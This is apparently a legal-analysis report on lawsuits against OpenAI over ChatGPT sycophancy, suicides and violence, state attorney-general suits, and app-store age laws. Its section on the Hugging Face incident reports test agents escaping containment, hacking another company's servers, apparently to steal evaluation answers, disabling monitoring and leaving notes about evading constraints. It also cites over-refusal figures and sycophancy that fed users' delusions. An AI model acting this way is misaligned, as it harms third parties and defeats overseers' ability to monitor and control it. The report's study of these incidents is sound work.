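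A filter checks a model's inputs or outputs without changing the model. The Raines allege that OpenAI already used one to block requests for copyrighted material but not conversations about self-harm, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Suit From Family of Teen Who Died by Suicide* (2025). This is probably their strongest alternative design, since the company was already using the technology for something less important. A filter would work less well in a case like that of Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old in Lebanon who died in April 2026. His father says ChatGPT acted as a philosophy mentor and counted 32 uses of "eudaimonia" and "flourishing" in three sessions, according to KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight*. A filter could catch the boy's direct questions about suicide but would be unlikely to block a discussion of the Stoics.

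Changing the system prompt is cheap and takes minutes, so a developer would struggle to call the cost unreasonable. But it is the least dependable of these alternatives. OpenAI tried it first in April 2025 and still had to withdraw the update.

The Raines also asked the court to make ChatGPT end conversations in which a user discusses methods of self-harm. This is feasible, since Microsoft limited its Bing chatbot to five exchanges per session in February 2023, after long chats had made it behave erratically. But ending a conversation may endanger a person in crisis. When Anthropic gave some Claude models the ability to end abusive conversations in 2025, the company instructed them not to do so if a user might be about to harm themselves or someone else. A cap that applies long before any crisis, like the one in Adam's Law, carries less of this risk.

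*Tort Liability for Failure to Age Gate* (Lawrence, Frischmann and Sholkoff, 2025) argues that courts should hold companies liable when they fail to take reasonable steps to keep minors out or give them suitable protections. Such a claim fits existing tort law and raises fewer speech problems, since it doesn't depend on what the model says or should have said. The paper adds in a footnote that other reliable signs of vulnerability could trigger the same duty. That extension would matter greatly for sycophancy, because most of the first eight plaintiffs in San Francisco were suing over harm to adults.

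### A worked risk-utility comparison

OpenAI's figures allow a rough version of the comparison a jury would make. In October 2025, the company estimated that 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so that was about 1.2 million people a week.

The company also compared two versions of GPT-5 on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm. The older version gave the desired kind of response in 77% of them and the newer one in 91%. If each of the 1.2 million people had one such conversation a week, the older version would fail to give that response in 276,000 conversations and the newer one in 108,000, so choosing the newer version would avoid 168,000 failures a week.

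Suppose the same change also made ChatGPT refuse a harmless request from one in 1,000 of its other users. That would be about 800,000 people a week, or nearly five needless refusals for each failure avoided. OpenAI didn't publish a figure for this, but models do refuse harmless requests. XSTest, a 2023 test by Paul Röttger and colleagues, contained 250 harmless questions that sounded dangerous, such as how to kill a Python process. Llama 2 refused 38% of them outright. Sam Altman conceded in October 2025 that OpenAI's mental-health restrictions had made ChatGPT less useful to many people who had no such problems.

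The result depends on how often each kind of mistake leads to serious harm. Suppose one failure in 10,000 does, and so does one needless refusal in 100,000, because the person needed an answer. The newer model then prevents about 17 serious harms a week and causes eight, so the older design fails the test. But OpenAI deliberately chose difficult conversations for its evaluation. If failures are ten times rarer in ordinary use, the newer model prevents fewer than two serious harms a week and still causes eight, so the older design passes. Both harm rates are invented, and experts at a real trial would largely be arguing over what they should be.

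The 91% figure is uncertain because the clinicians whom OpenAI asked to judge replies agreed with each other only 71–77% of the time, so another expert may have accepted some of the remaining failures. The figures also date from October 2025 and cover models that OpenAI has since replaced. But when the Oxford researchers tested a later model, GPT-5.5, it was among those that did badly with scattered signs of distress.

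Plaintiffs can get better numbers than these through discovery. National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) predicts that they will ask for internal safety evaluations and records of red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke a model into dangerous behaviour. The burden of proof also matters before a San Francisco jury, because under *Barker* OpenAI, rather than the plaintiffs, would have to fill the gaps in the calculation.

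### Causation

OpenAI says that Adam Raine had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used ChatGPT. That doesn't defeat the claim by itself, because a defendant can be liable even if the victim was already vulnerable, and in California a defect need only be a "substantial factor" in the harm. However, a defect isn't a substantial factor if the same harm would have happened without it.

Suicide is a further difficulty because courts have traditionally treated it as the person's own act, which breaks the chain of causation. In *Tate v. Canonica* (1960), a California appeals court made two exceptions. A negligent defendant can be liable if the injury left the person unable to resist the impulse, and a defendant who meant to cause serious distress can be liable if that distress was a substantial factor in the death. Nobody suggests that OpenAI wanted to distress its users. The families'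 better argument may be that the missing safeguard's whole purpose was to prevent suicide, so the suicide was foreseeable and didn't break the chain of causation.

Chat logs make part of the proof easier than in the social media cases. K.G.M.'s jury had to infer what years of scrolling had done to her, but Adam's parents can show exactly what ChatGPT wrote and when. They can't show what a safer model would have written, because a model can answer the same message differently each time. An expert could replay the logged conversation on the safer model several hundred times and count the dangerous replies, much as *DelusionEval* did with real conversation histories. This works only for the next reply, because a better reply would have changed what Adam wrote afterwards, and the two conversations would soon have diverged.

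Suppose a user has ten difficult conversations, each independent of the others. With a failure rate of 23%, the older model has a 93% chance (1 − 0.77¹⁰) of failing at least once. With a rate of 9%, the newer model has a 61% chance (1 − 0.91¹⁰). So if the family blames one terrible reply, OpenAI can say that a comparable reply would probably have happened anyway. The family can instead blame the accumulation of failures and argue that the better model would have cut the expected number from 2.3 to 0.9. This argument also fits the way sycophancy does harm, which is by accumulation.

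### Victims who never used the product

In April 2025 a gunman killed two people at Florida State University. The victims had no relationship with OpenAI, but California and Florida both let bystanders sue over defective products, just as a pedestrian can sue over a car's bad brakes. A product claim is difficult here because the gunman chose to shoot.

Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* summarises OpenAI's motion to dismiss one of the suits. The company says it had no means of knowing the shooter's plans and no legal duty to give any warning that might have stopped him. Both points have support. American law rarely requires anyone to protect others from a third person's crime unless a special relationship exists. The best-known exception is *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976), which required psychotherapists to take reasonable care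 to protect a person their patient threatens. A Florida appeals court declined to adopt that rule in 1991.

The plaintiffs therefore have a stronger argument that ChatGPT contributed to the danger than that OpenAI failed to report it. Florida courts recognise a duty when a company's own conduct creates a foreseeable risk, and Judge Conway found a duty on that basis in *Garcia*. The crime then breaks the chain of causation only if it was unforeseeable. How this applies to a chatbot will depend on the conversation logs. If the model answered scattered factual questions, it did little more than a library does, and the case would be one of misuse. The case comes near to an alignment failure only if a plan was becoming apparent in the conversation and the model helped to improve it, because the model then contributed something of its own.

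OpenAI's knowledge of the danger is much clearer in the suits over a school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, on 10 February 2026. Families allege that OpenAI had flagged the shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" and never told the police, according to Michigan Public (2026). Edelson PC (2026), which represents the families, says that the shooter opened a second account and continued, that OpenAI has acknowledged not alerting the police, and that Altman apologised publicly. Further suits in September alleged that public-relations officials had overruled the safety team's advice to refer the account to the authorities. OpenAI disputes this, according to OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026).

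If a duty to report depends on what the company knew, a developer can avoid it by not looking. Relying on Meta's internal research has the same drawback. Courts could reduce this problem by asking what a reasonable developer would have detected, rather than what this developer detected. With a wide duty, the police would also receive reports about many people who were only venting.

Sycophancy plays a larger part in the case of Suzanne Adams, an 83-year-old Connecticut woman whose son killed her and then himself in August 2025. Her heirs allege that ChatGPT intensified his "paranoid delusions" and helped direct them at her, according to Fortune (2025). Law360's *ChatGPT Murder Plot* summarises a North Carolina suit alleging that ChatGPT fed a woman's delusions about her husband before helping her plan his murder. If a model keeps agreeing with a user that a particular person is an enemy,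 violence against that person is far easier to foresee than an attack on strangers, and the harm comes from the model's own behaviour.

A third party can sometimes get a court order before anyone is hurt. In April 2026 a woman sued OpenAI because she feared that her former boyfriend would use ChatGPT to plan violence against her. A San Francisco judge quickly ordered OpenAI to keep his account blocked and hand over his chat logs, according to Bloomberg Law's *ChatGPT Account of Alleged Stalker to Remain Blocked, Judge Says*. OpenAI said it had already suspended the account when it first learned of the situation. Such an order works much faster than a damages claim, but it applies to one user and leaves the model unchanged.

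### What AB 316 rules out

California's AB 316 stops defendants from arguing that an AI system caused the harm autonomously. This adds little to a strict liability claim, since a carmaker could never escape strict liability by blaming the car. It matters more in negligence, where a developer might otherwise argue that its staff acted carefully and the model caused the harm autonomously.

Even there, the developer can make nearly the same argument, because the statute still allows evidence about foreseeability. OpenAI may say that sycophancy emerged from training in a way nobody could have predicted. That argument would have been reasonable before April 2025. It became much weaker once OpenAI published an explanation of how the behaviour arises, and each new incident report will weaken it further for every developer.

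The law took effect on 1 January 2026, after Adam Raine's death and before Mathias Habib's. California courts usually presume that a new statute doesn't change the legal effect of past conduct, but they apply new rules about how to conduct a trial to pending cases. OpenAI and the families could reasonably disagree about whether this law changes the legal effect of past conduct or only how a trial is conducted.

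### What has changed since the suits

OpenAI has changed ChatGPT several times since the Raines sued. These are the main changes, with the April 2025 withdrawal for comparison:

| Change | Date | What it altered | Whom it reached |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withdrawal of the GPT-4o update | April 2025 | The model | All ChatGPT users |
| Parental controls and distress alerts | September 2025 | Account settings | Teenagers with accounts linked to a parent's |
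| GPT-5 update for sensitive conversations | October 2025 | The model | Users of ChatGPT's default model |
| Age prediction | January 2026 | Which rules apply to an account | Users the system takes for minors |
| Removal of GPT-4o from ChatGPT | February 2026 | The choice of models | Mostly paying users who still preferred it |

Carrier Management says the parental controls came in the wake of the *Raine* suit, and the timing suggests the suit probably had some influence. But regulators, senators and newspapers were also pressing OpenAI in the same months. OpenAI made the April withdrawal because users had complained and the company was embarrassed, four months before the Raines sued.

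OpenAI removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT when it launched GPT-5 in August 2025, then restored it for paying customers within days because so many users missed it. By the time OpenAI retired the model for good six months later, it faced a dozen suits over it. Tech Justice Law's *Case Update* describes the first coordinated cases as arising from GPT-4o. Mathias Habib's alleged conversations about suicide took place after GPT-4o was retired, so his father's case will have to rest on a later model. This also weakens the argument that all the coordinated suits concern the same version.

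The interface changes are the easiest to check, and they did badly in an early test. In October 2025 Geoffrey Fowler of the *Washington Post* got around the parental controls in about five minutes by logging out and opening a new account. When he tested the distress alert, it took about a day to arrive. Age prediction should make it harder to avoid the controls with a new account, since it doesn't depend on a parent linking the accounts, but it makes errors, as every method of estimating age does.

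Tests of the models have produced mixed results. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, put 120 prompts about suicide, eating disorders and drugs to GPT-4o and to the first release of GPT-5, which replaced it. The group judged 43% of GPT-4o's replies harmful and 53% of GPT-5's. It tested the models before the October update and without ChatGPT's extra safeguards. OpenAI's comparison covers that update and shows a large improvement, but no outside group appears to have repeated the company's test on the same conversations.

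OpenAI also reported in October 2025 that the updated GPT-5 stayed more than 95% reliable in long conversations. GPT-5.5 did poorly in the Oxford experiment, but the two tests probably measured different things, since the Oxford signs of distress were mostly indirect. *DelusionEval* also found no reliable improvement in newer models. Developers seem to have trained their models to handle open discussions of suicide like those in the first lawsuits, but they have made less progress with users who never say outright that anything is wrong.

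## State lawsuits over safety claims and escaped AI agents

Each family suing over ChatGPT has to prove what the chatbot did to one person. A state attorney general sues on behalf of the public, so the state often doesn't have to prove the hardest parts of a private case, such as that a safer model would have saved a particular user. At least ten American states had sued OpenAI by early December 2026. Nine of these suits are mainly about ChatGPT, and California's is about AI agents that broke into another company's computers during OpenAI's tests.

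### Suing without an injured plaintiff

Consumer-protection statutes let a state act against a misleading claim even if it hurt no one. Iowa's attorney general, for example, can get an injunction without proving that the company meant to deceive or that anyone relied on the claim or lost money. California's Unfair Competition Law covers any "unlawful, unfair or fraudulent" business act or practice, and a statement counts as fraudulent if it is likely to deceive the public. Private plaintiffs can sue under the same law only if they have lost money or property, a condition voters added in 2004.

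Public nuisance law covers dangers rather than statements. In California, a nuisance is public if it affects a whole community, or a considerable number of people, at the same time. A private person can sue over a public nuisance only if they suffered a special injury that others did not. The state can sue without such an injury, and it can ask a judge to order abatement, which requires the defendant to pay for removing or reducing the danger.

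Hugging Face, the company OpenAI's escaped agents broke into, could sue for its own losses. Everyone else who uses a networked computer faces a slightly higher risk, but that ordinarily doesn't give them a legal claim.

On 12 November, four non-profits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the Unfair Competition Law. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites agents that allegedly tried to hack a university's digital library, got into an Australian government health database and sent a false report to the Philadelphia police. Under a 2023 ruling, *California Medical Association v. Aetna*, an organisation can meet the lost-property condition by showing that it diverted its own resources to counter the practice it is challenging. The non-profits will have to prove that they did this. The state doesn't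 have to, but its suit covers only one developer.

### Florida and the eight October suits

Florida's attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI on 1 June 2026. PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026) describes ten counts against five OpenAI entities and Altman personally, including negligence, strict liability, deceptive trade practices, fraudulent misrepresentation and public nuisance. Uthmeier combined the families' legal theories with others that a state can use more easily. Florida is seeking penalties of up to $10,000 per wilful violation. According to Open Class Actions' *Florida Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT*, it also wants orders that OpenAI stop misrepresenting ChatGPT's risks and stop collecting data from children under 13 without their parents' consent.

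On 14 October Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI separately in their own courts. Bernard and Hendrix found that the eight states share the same counsel and that long passages of their complaints are identical. All but Arizona have Republican attorneys general, and the group is much smaller than the 42 attorneys general who sued Meta in 2023, according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026). In a letter, the Iowa Attorney General asked for permission to hire a private law firm on a contingent fee. Such fees let a small office afford a long lawsuit against OpenAI, but a firm that takes a share of the money has less reason to hold out for changes to the model.

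The states' main charge, like the one against Meta, is that OpenAI knew its product was harmful and told the public it was safe. They describe ChatGPT's sycophancy and simulated emotion as ways of keeping people engaged and dependent, much as the earlier suits described endless feeds. They also accuse OpenAI of creating a false appearance of safety through its largely abandoned non-profit status, an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research, and the age ratings it claimed for its app. The alleged harms range from suicide and violence to bad tax advice and weaker critical thinking. Arizona adds that ChatGPT encourages teenagers to share personal information and sometimes discourages them from sharing it with their parents, according to the Associated Press' *Eight U.S. states are suing OpenAI, saying its hurting kids* (2026).

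As in New Mexico's case against Meta, a deception claim doesn't require proof of a design defect. The states need only show that OpenAI promised something ChatGPT didn't deliver, which lets them challenge sycophancy towards adults as well as children. But the promise has to be definite, because courts dismiss vague praise as "puffery". The states also attack a claim to be "trustworthy and reliable", which comes close to puffery. A statement that every model passes a named safety test before release would be much easier to prove false.

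An order based on deception alone may also leave the model unchanged, because a company can cure a misleading statement by rewriting it. The company could give users better warnings while the chatbot stays just as sycophantic. Warnings can help a company defend itself in court, as in *Walters*, a defamation case that OpenAI won partly because ChatGPT had warned users about errors.

*OpenAI and the Multistate AG Investigation*, by The Innovation Attorney, describes a stronger theory, in which the unfair practice is the product's design. Under this theory, OpenAI built a product to win users' approval at the expense of accuracy, then released it without adequate tests. A judge who accepted this could order changes to the product as well as the advertising. However, deciding whether a practice is unfair usually involves weighing its harms against its benefits, so the state would face some of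 the same argument over risk and utility as the families.

The claims about children's data avoid most of these difficulties because they don't depend on anything ChatGPT writes. The states say OpenAI collected and used children's information without proper consent and without taking appropriate steps to find out which users were children. Montana also relies on its privacy law. Such claims can sometimes lead to changes in a model. In 2022 the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency, settled with WW, formerly Weight Watchers, over an app for children, and WW had to delete algorithms it had built with the children's data. A similar order could force OpenAI to retrain a model, which would cost far more than a fine.

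In the October suits, the states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack as evidence that its agents may commit computer crimes or act against a user's intentions. Only Iowa brings a separate count over the testing of agents. Unlike California's law, Iowa's consumer-fraud statute covers only conduct connected with selling or advertising goods and services, so it would apply to a laboratory test only if a judge accepted that the test was part of selling ChatGPT.

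### The Hugging Face attack and California's complaint

On 21 July 2026 OpenAI announced what it called an "unprecedented cyber incident", according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). AI agents had escaped from a test environment that OpenAI thought was isolated and had broken into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. OpenAI had been measuring how well the models could hack, and had removed safeguards that restrain its released products.

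In a letter to Altman published by the Iowa Attorney General (2026), fifteen attorneys general say the agents were apparently trying to steal the answers to their own evaluation. If so, the incident is a clear case of overreach. In summarizing the letter, the Pennsylvania attorney general wrongly says OpenAI "released" the experimental model. The legal difficulty arises entirely because OpenAI had not released it.

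The letter, dated 3 August, told OpenAI to preserve its records, protect whistleblowers and stop this kind of test until it could show it was able to run one safely. Alabama announced a subpoena three weeks later. California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation in September, served a subpoena on 30 September and sued on 16 November.

California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of knowingly developing advanced models without adequate safeguards or monitoring, and of misleading the public about both. It relies on the Unfair Competition Law and on public nuisance. Some of the underlying facts come from OpenAI itself, and others are so far only the state's allegations:

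| Point | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents under test escaped and broke into Hugging Face | OpenAI admits it |
| OpenAI learned of the attack from Hugging Face | OpenAI's own account, which California uses against it |
| The attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents | California alleges it |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | California says OpenAI admitted this to the attorney general's office |
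| Agents in internal use were able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring | OpenAI reported it in October, according to California |
| OpenAI missed or ignored signs of escape in the preceding weeks | California alleges it |
| OpenAI's statements about containment and oversight were misleading | California alleges it |
| OpenAI obstructed the state's investigation | California alleges it; OpenAI says it has engaged constructively |
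| OpenAI broke the law | No court appears to have ruled on this |

It is unclear what the figure of 80 counts. Bonta's complaint refers to losses of control over agents, while his press release, *It’s the Golden State, not the Wild West* (California Attorney General, 2026), describes the Hugging Face attack as one of "at least 80 cyber incidents". An agent that ignores an instruction to stop has escaped control but may not have attacked anyone. The state complains that OpenAI hasn't answered detailed questions about the incidents, so Bonta may not know how many were serious. OpenAI's public replies, as quoted by Boone and others, neither confirm nor dispute the number.

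The report about monitoring may be more worrying than the total. In the incidents METR had documented, no agent effectively disabled its monitors. If OpenAI's agents did so, even briefly, the company could no longer assume that every escape would appear in its logs.

OpenAI says California has singled it out over a problem that every major AI developer has identified. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) quotes the company's list of its actions since July: it published a technical report, commissioned and published an independent one, notified affected organisations, strengthened its safeguards and set up a framework for disclosing further misalignment. These steps don't answer the charge that its earlier assurances were false, but they are more relevant to whether any danger remains for a judge to abate.

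### The public right

Public nuisance law began with blocked roads and polluted rivers, which everyone in the area was entitled to use. OpenAI can argue that breaking into one company's servers is a wrong against that company, and that even 80 such private wrongs don't amount to a public one. California answers that almost any service that relies on an internet connection could be at risk next time, and that governments, businesses and individuals shouldn't have to pay to protect themselves from OpenAI's experiments. On this view, the public right is the safe use of connected computers, and the attack on Hugging Face is evidence of the danger to everyone else.

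Courts have become wary of stretching nuisance law to cover consumer products. In 2021 Oklahoma's Supreme Court threw out a $465 million opioid judgment against Johnson & Johnson, partly because the company had no control over the drugs once it had sold them. OpenAI can't make that argument, because it ran the agents itself. It is more like a quarry whose blasting throws rock onto the neighbouring road. California's claim is in this respect more traditional than the one that succeeded against Meta, where the New Mexico judge had to treat a social network like a polluting factory.

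The claim is weaker on whether the danger continues. In New Mexico, the judge would order a remedy only for harm that existed or was highly probable. OpenAI can argue the nuisance has ended if its new safeguards work. California alleges that similar attacks have come to light since July, including access to databases of widely used code and to foreign government health records. It will matter whether those attacks happened after July or OpenAI only discovered them then.

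### Research as a business practice

The Unfair Competition Law applies to business practices. OpenAI could argue that an internal experiment isn't one because it involves no customer or sale, but this defence is probably weak. California courts read the statute broadly, and OpenAI tests models to sell them, just as a drug company runs trials to sell drugs.

OpenAI has a better argument against the deception claim, since a statement about laboratory procedures doesn't obviously persuade anyone to buy a chatbot. The closest precedent is *Kasky v. Nike* (2002), in which California's Supreme Court treated Nike's public statements about working conditions in its suppliers' factories as commercial speech, which has less First Amendment protection. The court reasoned that Nike had made factual claims about its own operations to promote its sales. An assurance to customers that OpenAI tests its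 models in secure environments under constant oversight looks very similar. The same assurance in a technical paper for other researchers would be harder to classify.

The deception claim also largely determines how much money is at stake. Smalley reports that California wants $2,500 for each violation by each defendant, and the complaint names two OpenAI entities. If each loss of control counts as one violation, 80 of them would come to $200,000 per defendant, or $400,000 in total. If each Californian who received a misleading assurance counts as one, a million recipients would come to $2.5 billion per defendant. Courts have accepted large counts before. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld about $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson, calculated from individual marketing communications about pelvic mesh implants.

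### Foreseeing what nobody asked for

Bonta calls the attack "entirely foreseeable", but he also states in his complaint that OpenAI's models "do not behave predictably". These claims are compatible because the law generally requires a defendant to foresee the kind of harm, not the exact sequence of events. OpenAI had given capable models a hacking task and removed their safeguards. It could know that an escape might harm someone without foreseeing an attack on Hugging Face in particular.

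OpenAI had instructed the agents to find and exploit weaknesses, but only inside the test. The agents carried this assigned activity beyond its permitted limits, which is easier to anticipate than an agent committing a crime unrelated to its task. California's AB 316 also prevents OpenAI from arguing that the agents caused the harm autonomously.

It is harder to establish what OpenAI knew. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), the lead paint case, a California appeals court required proof that the manufacturers had actually known of the hazard their promotion would create. A judge who applied that rule to OpenAI would want evidence of what it knew about this test environment and these models. California points to OpenAI's warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks, which go back nearly a decade. But a company can take a risk seriously in general and still wrongly believe that its own laboratory is secure.

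Specific warnings would be much stronger evidence. The fifteen attorneys general cite press reports that monitoring systems had been disconnected during earlier tests, and that an agent had left notes, apparently for later versions of itself, about getting around OpenAI's internal constraints. The 80 losses of control could be stronger still, depending on their dates. If fifty of them happened before July, the attack on Hugging Face would look almost inevitable. If most came later, they would show a continuing danger but would be weak evidence of what OpenAI could have foreseen that summer.

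OpenAI's reply doesn't help it much here. If every major developer has identified the problem, OpenAI could presumably see it too, unless they all identified it only after July.

### What a judge could order

The states have asked for very different things. The fifteen attorneys general wanted one kind of hacking test halted. Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports that some of the October demands would restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that they are aligned with human values. *Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that on 28 September Florida asked its court to halt all development of OpenAI's models, arguing that the company can't properly regulate its own technology. The court appears not to have ruled on that request by early December.

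An injunction has to tell the defendant fairly precisely what to do. An order to make a model "aligned with human values" would not be precise enough, because there is no accepted test for alignment and a model might behave well only while it is being tested. An order to halt would be clear and easy to check, but extremely broad. A ban on hacking tests could increase the danger, because a developer that can't test whether a model is able to break into other computers may unknowingly release one that can.

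Containment is a better subject for a court order. A judge could require OpenAI to disconnect test systems from the internet, have outside engineers try to break out before each new series of tests, keep someone on watch with authority to stop a run, and report any escape to affected organisations and the state within a fixed time. Courts have long imposed similar engineering requirements on polluters. Such an order would also apply to unreleased models, which design codes and the Online Safety Act don't cover.

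Training is harder to regulate by injunction. A judge can't sensibly specify how to reward a model, because even its developer learns by experiment which rewards produce which behaviour. But a court could require OpenAI to measure how often its agents exceed their permissions and to confine them more tightly until the rate falls. Anthropic found that more alignment training made its models less likely to explain away evidence of a real attack, which suggests that a developer could comply by changing the model. Someone other than the developer would have to keep the test cases secret, as with a test for sycophancy.

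A judge couldn't supervise such an order alone. The Meta settlement provides for an independent auditor with access to the company's systems, and an AI developer would need something similar. The auditor would have to read the logs of hacking experiments, which contain trade secrets and possibly instructions for real attacks, so the public would see little of the auditor's findings. The order would also need regular revision, because controls that contain this year's agents may not contain the next generation. Several generations could be released before a court decides an appeal.

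The attorneys general seem aware of these limits. In September, according to Bonta's office, he and 24 others asked Congress for mandatory federal oversight of safety testing, led by experts, and for government investigators with direct access to companies' records. They wanted this in addition to the states' own powers.

OpenAI is headquartered in San Francisco, so a California judge has clear authority over how it runs its laboratories. A Florida judge who halted development there would be regulating work in another state for the benefit of people everywhere, which would invite a constitutional challenge. With ten states suing in ten courts, OpenAI could also face conflicting orders, none of which would bind rivals that train similar agents. A settlement might avoid some of these problems, since OpenAI could agree to one set of controls for all the states.

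### Safety disclosures as evidence

Much of the evidence in these suits comes from OpenAI. The fifteen attorneys general repeatedly quoted its incident report and used its wording to describe the tests they wanted stopped. According to Boone, California relies on OpenAI's October disclosure about disabled monitoring and on a research report, published about a month later, that more capable models are harder to supervise. The Innovation Attorney's theory of unfair design rests on OpenAI's own explanation of how a GPT-4o update became sycophantic. Altman's interviews are also useful to the states. *Kansas AG moves to sue OpenAI over safety of ChatGPT* (Opsahl, 2026) reports that when Iowa's attorney general, Brenna Bird, announced her suit, she quoted his remark to Politico that "the world should accept some bad things happening" in return for the technology's benefits.

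System cards, in which developers publish test results for a new model, carry the same risk. Other researchers can learn something important from a card that records a model deceiving its monitors, but a plaintiff can also use it to show a jury that the developer knew about the behavior.

These lawsuits could lead developers to disclose less. Nike stopped publishing its corporate-responsibility report after the *Kasky* ruling and resumed only in 2005, after the case had settled. There is some evidence of a similar reaction at Meta, whose internal research leaked in 2021 and later helped New Mexico win its case. Jason Sattizahn, a former Meta researcher, told a Senate subcommittee in 2025 that the company's lawyers had restricted research on children in virtual reality after the leak. Meta denied suppressing such research. Cutting back on internal research would do more harm at an AI developer,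 because outsiders could also survey the users Meta studied, but nobody outside OpenAI can find out how its unreleased agents behave.

OpenAI's complaint about being singled out has some merit, because a developer that publishes detailed accounts of its failures is easier to sue than one that publishes nothing. The non-profits' suit doesn't fully correct this imbalance, since two of its examples, the false police report and an agent's access to paywalled Georgia voting data, come from incidents that Anthropic disclosed.

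The opposing argument is that disclosure means little if nobody can enforce it. Most published safety policies began as voluntary promises. Without deception law, a company could advertise constant monitoring, attract customers and investors who care about safety, and then save money by not doing it. California alleges something close to this in claiming that OpenAI broke its own internal policies. If the state wins, developers will have to treat their safety policies as commitments, and their lawyers will want to check before publication whether the engineers can keep them.

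The Meta cases support this argument better than they support the worry about candour. New Mexico's jury penalised Meta for misleading the public, not for studying teenagers. Publishing unwelcome findings therefore helps protect a developer against a deception claim, even though it also helps a plaintiff prove knowledge in a nuisance or negligence case. Silence isn't a reliable defence either, because California can subpoena internal records, treats OpenAI's thin answers as part of its grievance, and requires some publication under its frontier AI law.

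Safety policies could become vaguer, as privacy policies did. In the late 1990s the Federal Trade Commission began to treat broken privacy promises as deception. Companies kept publishing privacy policies, but the policies became longer and much vaguer. In a safety policy, "staff monitor every test" could become "we use monitoring appropriate to the risk", which is harder to break and gives readers almost no information.

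Legislators could reduce the damage by treating promises and incident reports differently. American aviation law does something similar. After an accident, plaintiffs suing for damages can't use the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions, but they can prove the same facts with other evidence. A similar rule for AI could stop states from using an incident report filed promptly and in full to prove liability, while keeping developers fully liable for false assurances. The rule would work only if investigators could get the underlying logs. Bonta says OpenAI has so far answered his subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public material and redacted copies of a few dozen messages.

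## App-store and device rules

A state's lawsuit against OpenAI may take years, but Apple and Google could stop new downloads of ChatGPT within hours. Most phones get their apps from one of these two companies' stores, so legislators have started passing laws that use the stores to check ages and give parents control over downloads. The stores' own rules for AI apps come closer than these laws to regulating what a chatbot does.

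### How the laws work

Texas, Utah, Louisiana and Alabama have passed broadly similar app-store accountability acts. Texas's *App Store Accountability Act* requires a store to verify whether each new account holder is a child (under 13), a younger teenager (13 to 15), an older teenager (16 or 17) or an adult. The store must link a minor's account to a parent's account and get the parent's separate approval for each download or purchase.

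The store also makes an age signal available to the app's developer, who must check both parts of it: the user's age category and the parent's decision. Texas's lawyer explained the signal's purpose at a December 2025 court hearing, according to the transcript in CCIA's *Appendix to Emergency Application for Vacatur* (2026). He said that stores often know their customers' ages but had no obligation to tell the apps, so even a careful developer could give a 14-year-old something meant for adults.

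From 1 January 2027, California's AB 1043 will require operating systems to ask whoever sets up a phone or computer for the user's age, and to pass an age bracket to the apps. Fazlullah, Grosshans and colleagues (2026), in *Protecting Kids Online in the AI Era*, note that this age bracket relies on the age a parent declares. Nobody has to verify that age, and the parent doesn't have to approve downloads. In August the legislature passed AB 1856, which exempts open-source operating systems, according to Slashdot's *California's Age Verification Bill Passes with Linux Exemption Intact* (2026).

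Meta, X and Snap supported Alabama's app-store law, while Apple and Google fought it, as Everett (2026) reports in *Apple and Google's trade group sued Marshall over Meta-backed app store law*. Meta has an obvious interest in making someone else responsible for checking ages. Google did support California's version, which requires much less of app stores.

### The court challenges

CCIA, a trade association whose members include Apple and Google, and a student group sued Texas separately over its app age verification law. Judge Robert Pitman blocked the law in December 2025. Cobler and Nguyen (2026) report in *Supreme Court lets Texas app age verification law stay in effect* that he compared it to making every bookstore check customers' ages at the door and get a parent's consent before a teenager could enter. At the hearing, he had said that parents already pay for the phone and can make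 the rules. The state's lawyer replied that parents can't easily judge unfamiliar apps, and mentioned a supposed Bible app that turned out to contain pornography.

The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers Texas, let the law take effect on 28 May 2026 and gave its reasons a week later. It thought the law probably regulates commercial transactions, since people give their data in exchange even for free apps. Texas would then need to show only a "reasonable fit" between the law and its aim of protecting children. In *Fifth Circuit Keeps Doing Fifth Circuit Things*, Goldman, who opposes all such age checks, criticises the court for lifting the block before explaining why. On 6 July, the Supreme Court declined to intervene. The Fifth Circuit was due to hear the appeal in August, but appears not to have ruled by early December.

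The Fifth Circuit's reasoning could help states that want to restrict children's access to chatbots. If the law regulates the download, a court doesn't have to decide whether the chatbot's replies are protected speech, a question Judge Conway left open in *Garcia*. The reasoning would help much less with a law about what the chatbot may say.

Utah protected its law in a different way, by removing the attorney general's power to enforce it after CCIA sued in February 2026. This left enforcement to private lawsuits. CCIA dropped its case because there was no longer a state enforcer to sue, according to the law firm Wiley's *Key Developments With State App Store Accountability Acts* (2026). Companies may now have to wait until somebody sues them before they can challenge the law, according to McDermott's *Effort to invalidate original Utah App Store Act voluntarily dismissed* (2026).

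CCIA sued Alabama in October. The state's law takes effect on 1 January, but its attorney general is accepting comments on the age-verification rules until 8 January. As of early December, Texas's law is the only one of the five in force.

### One download by a 14-year-old

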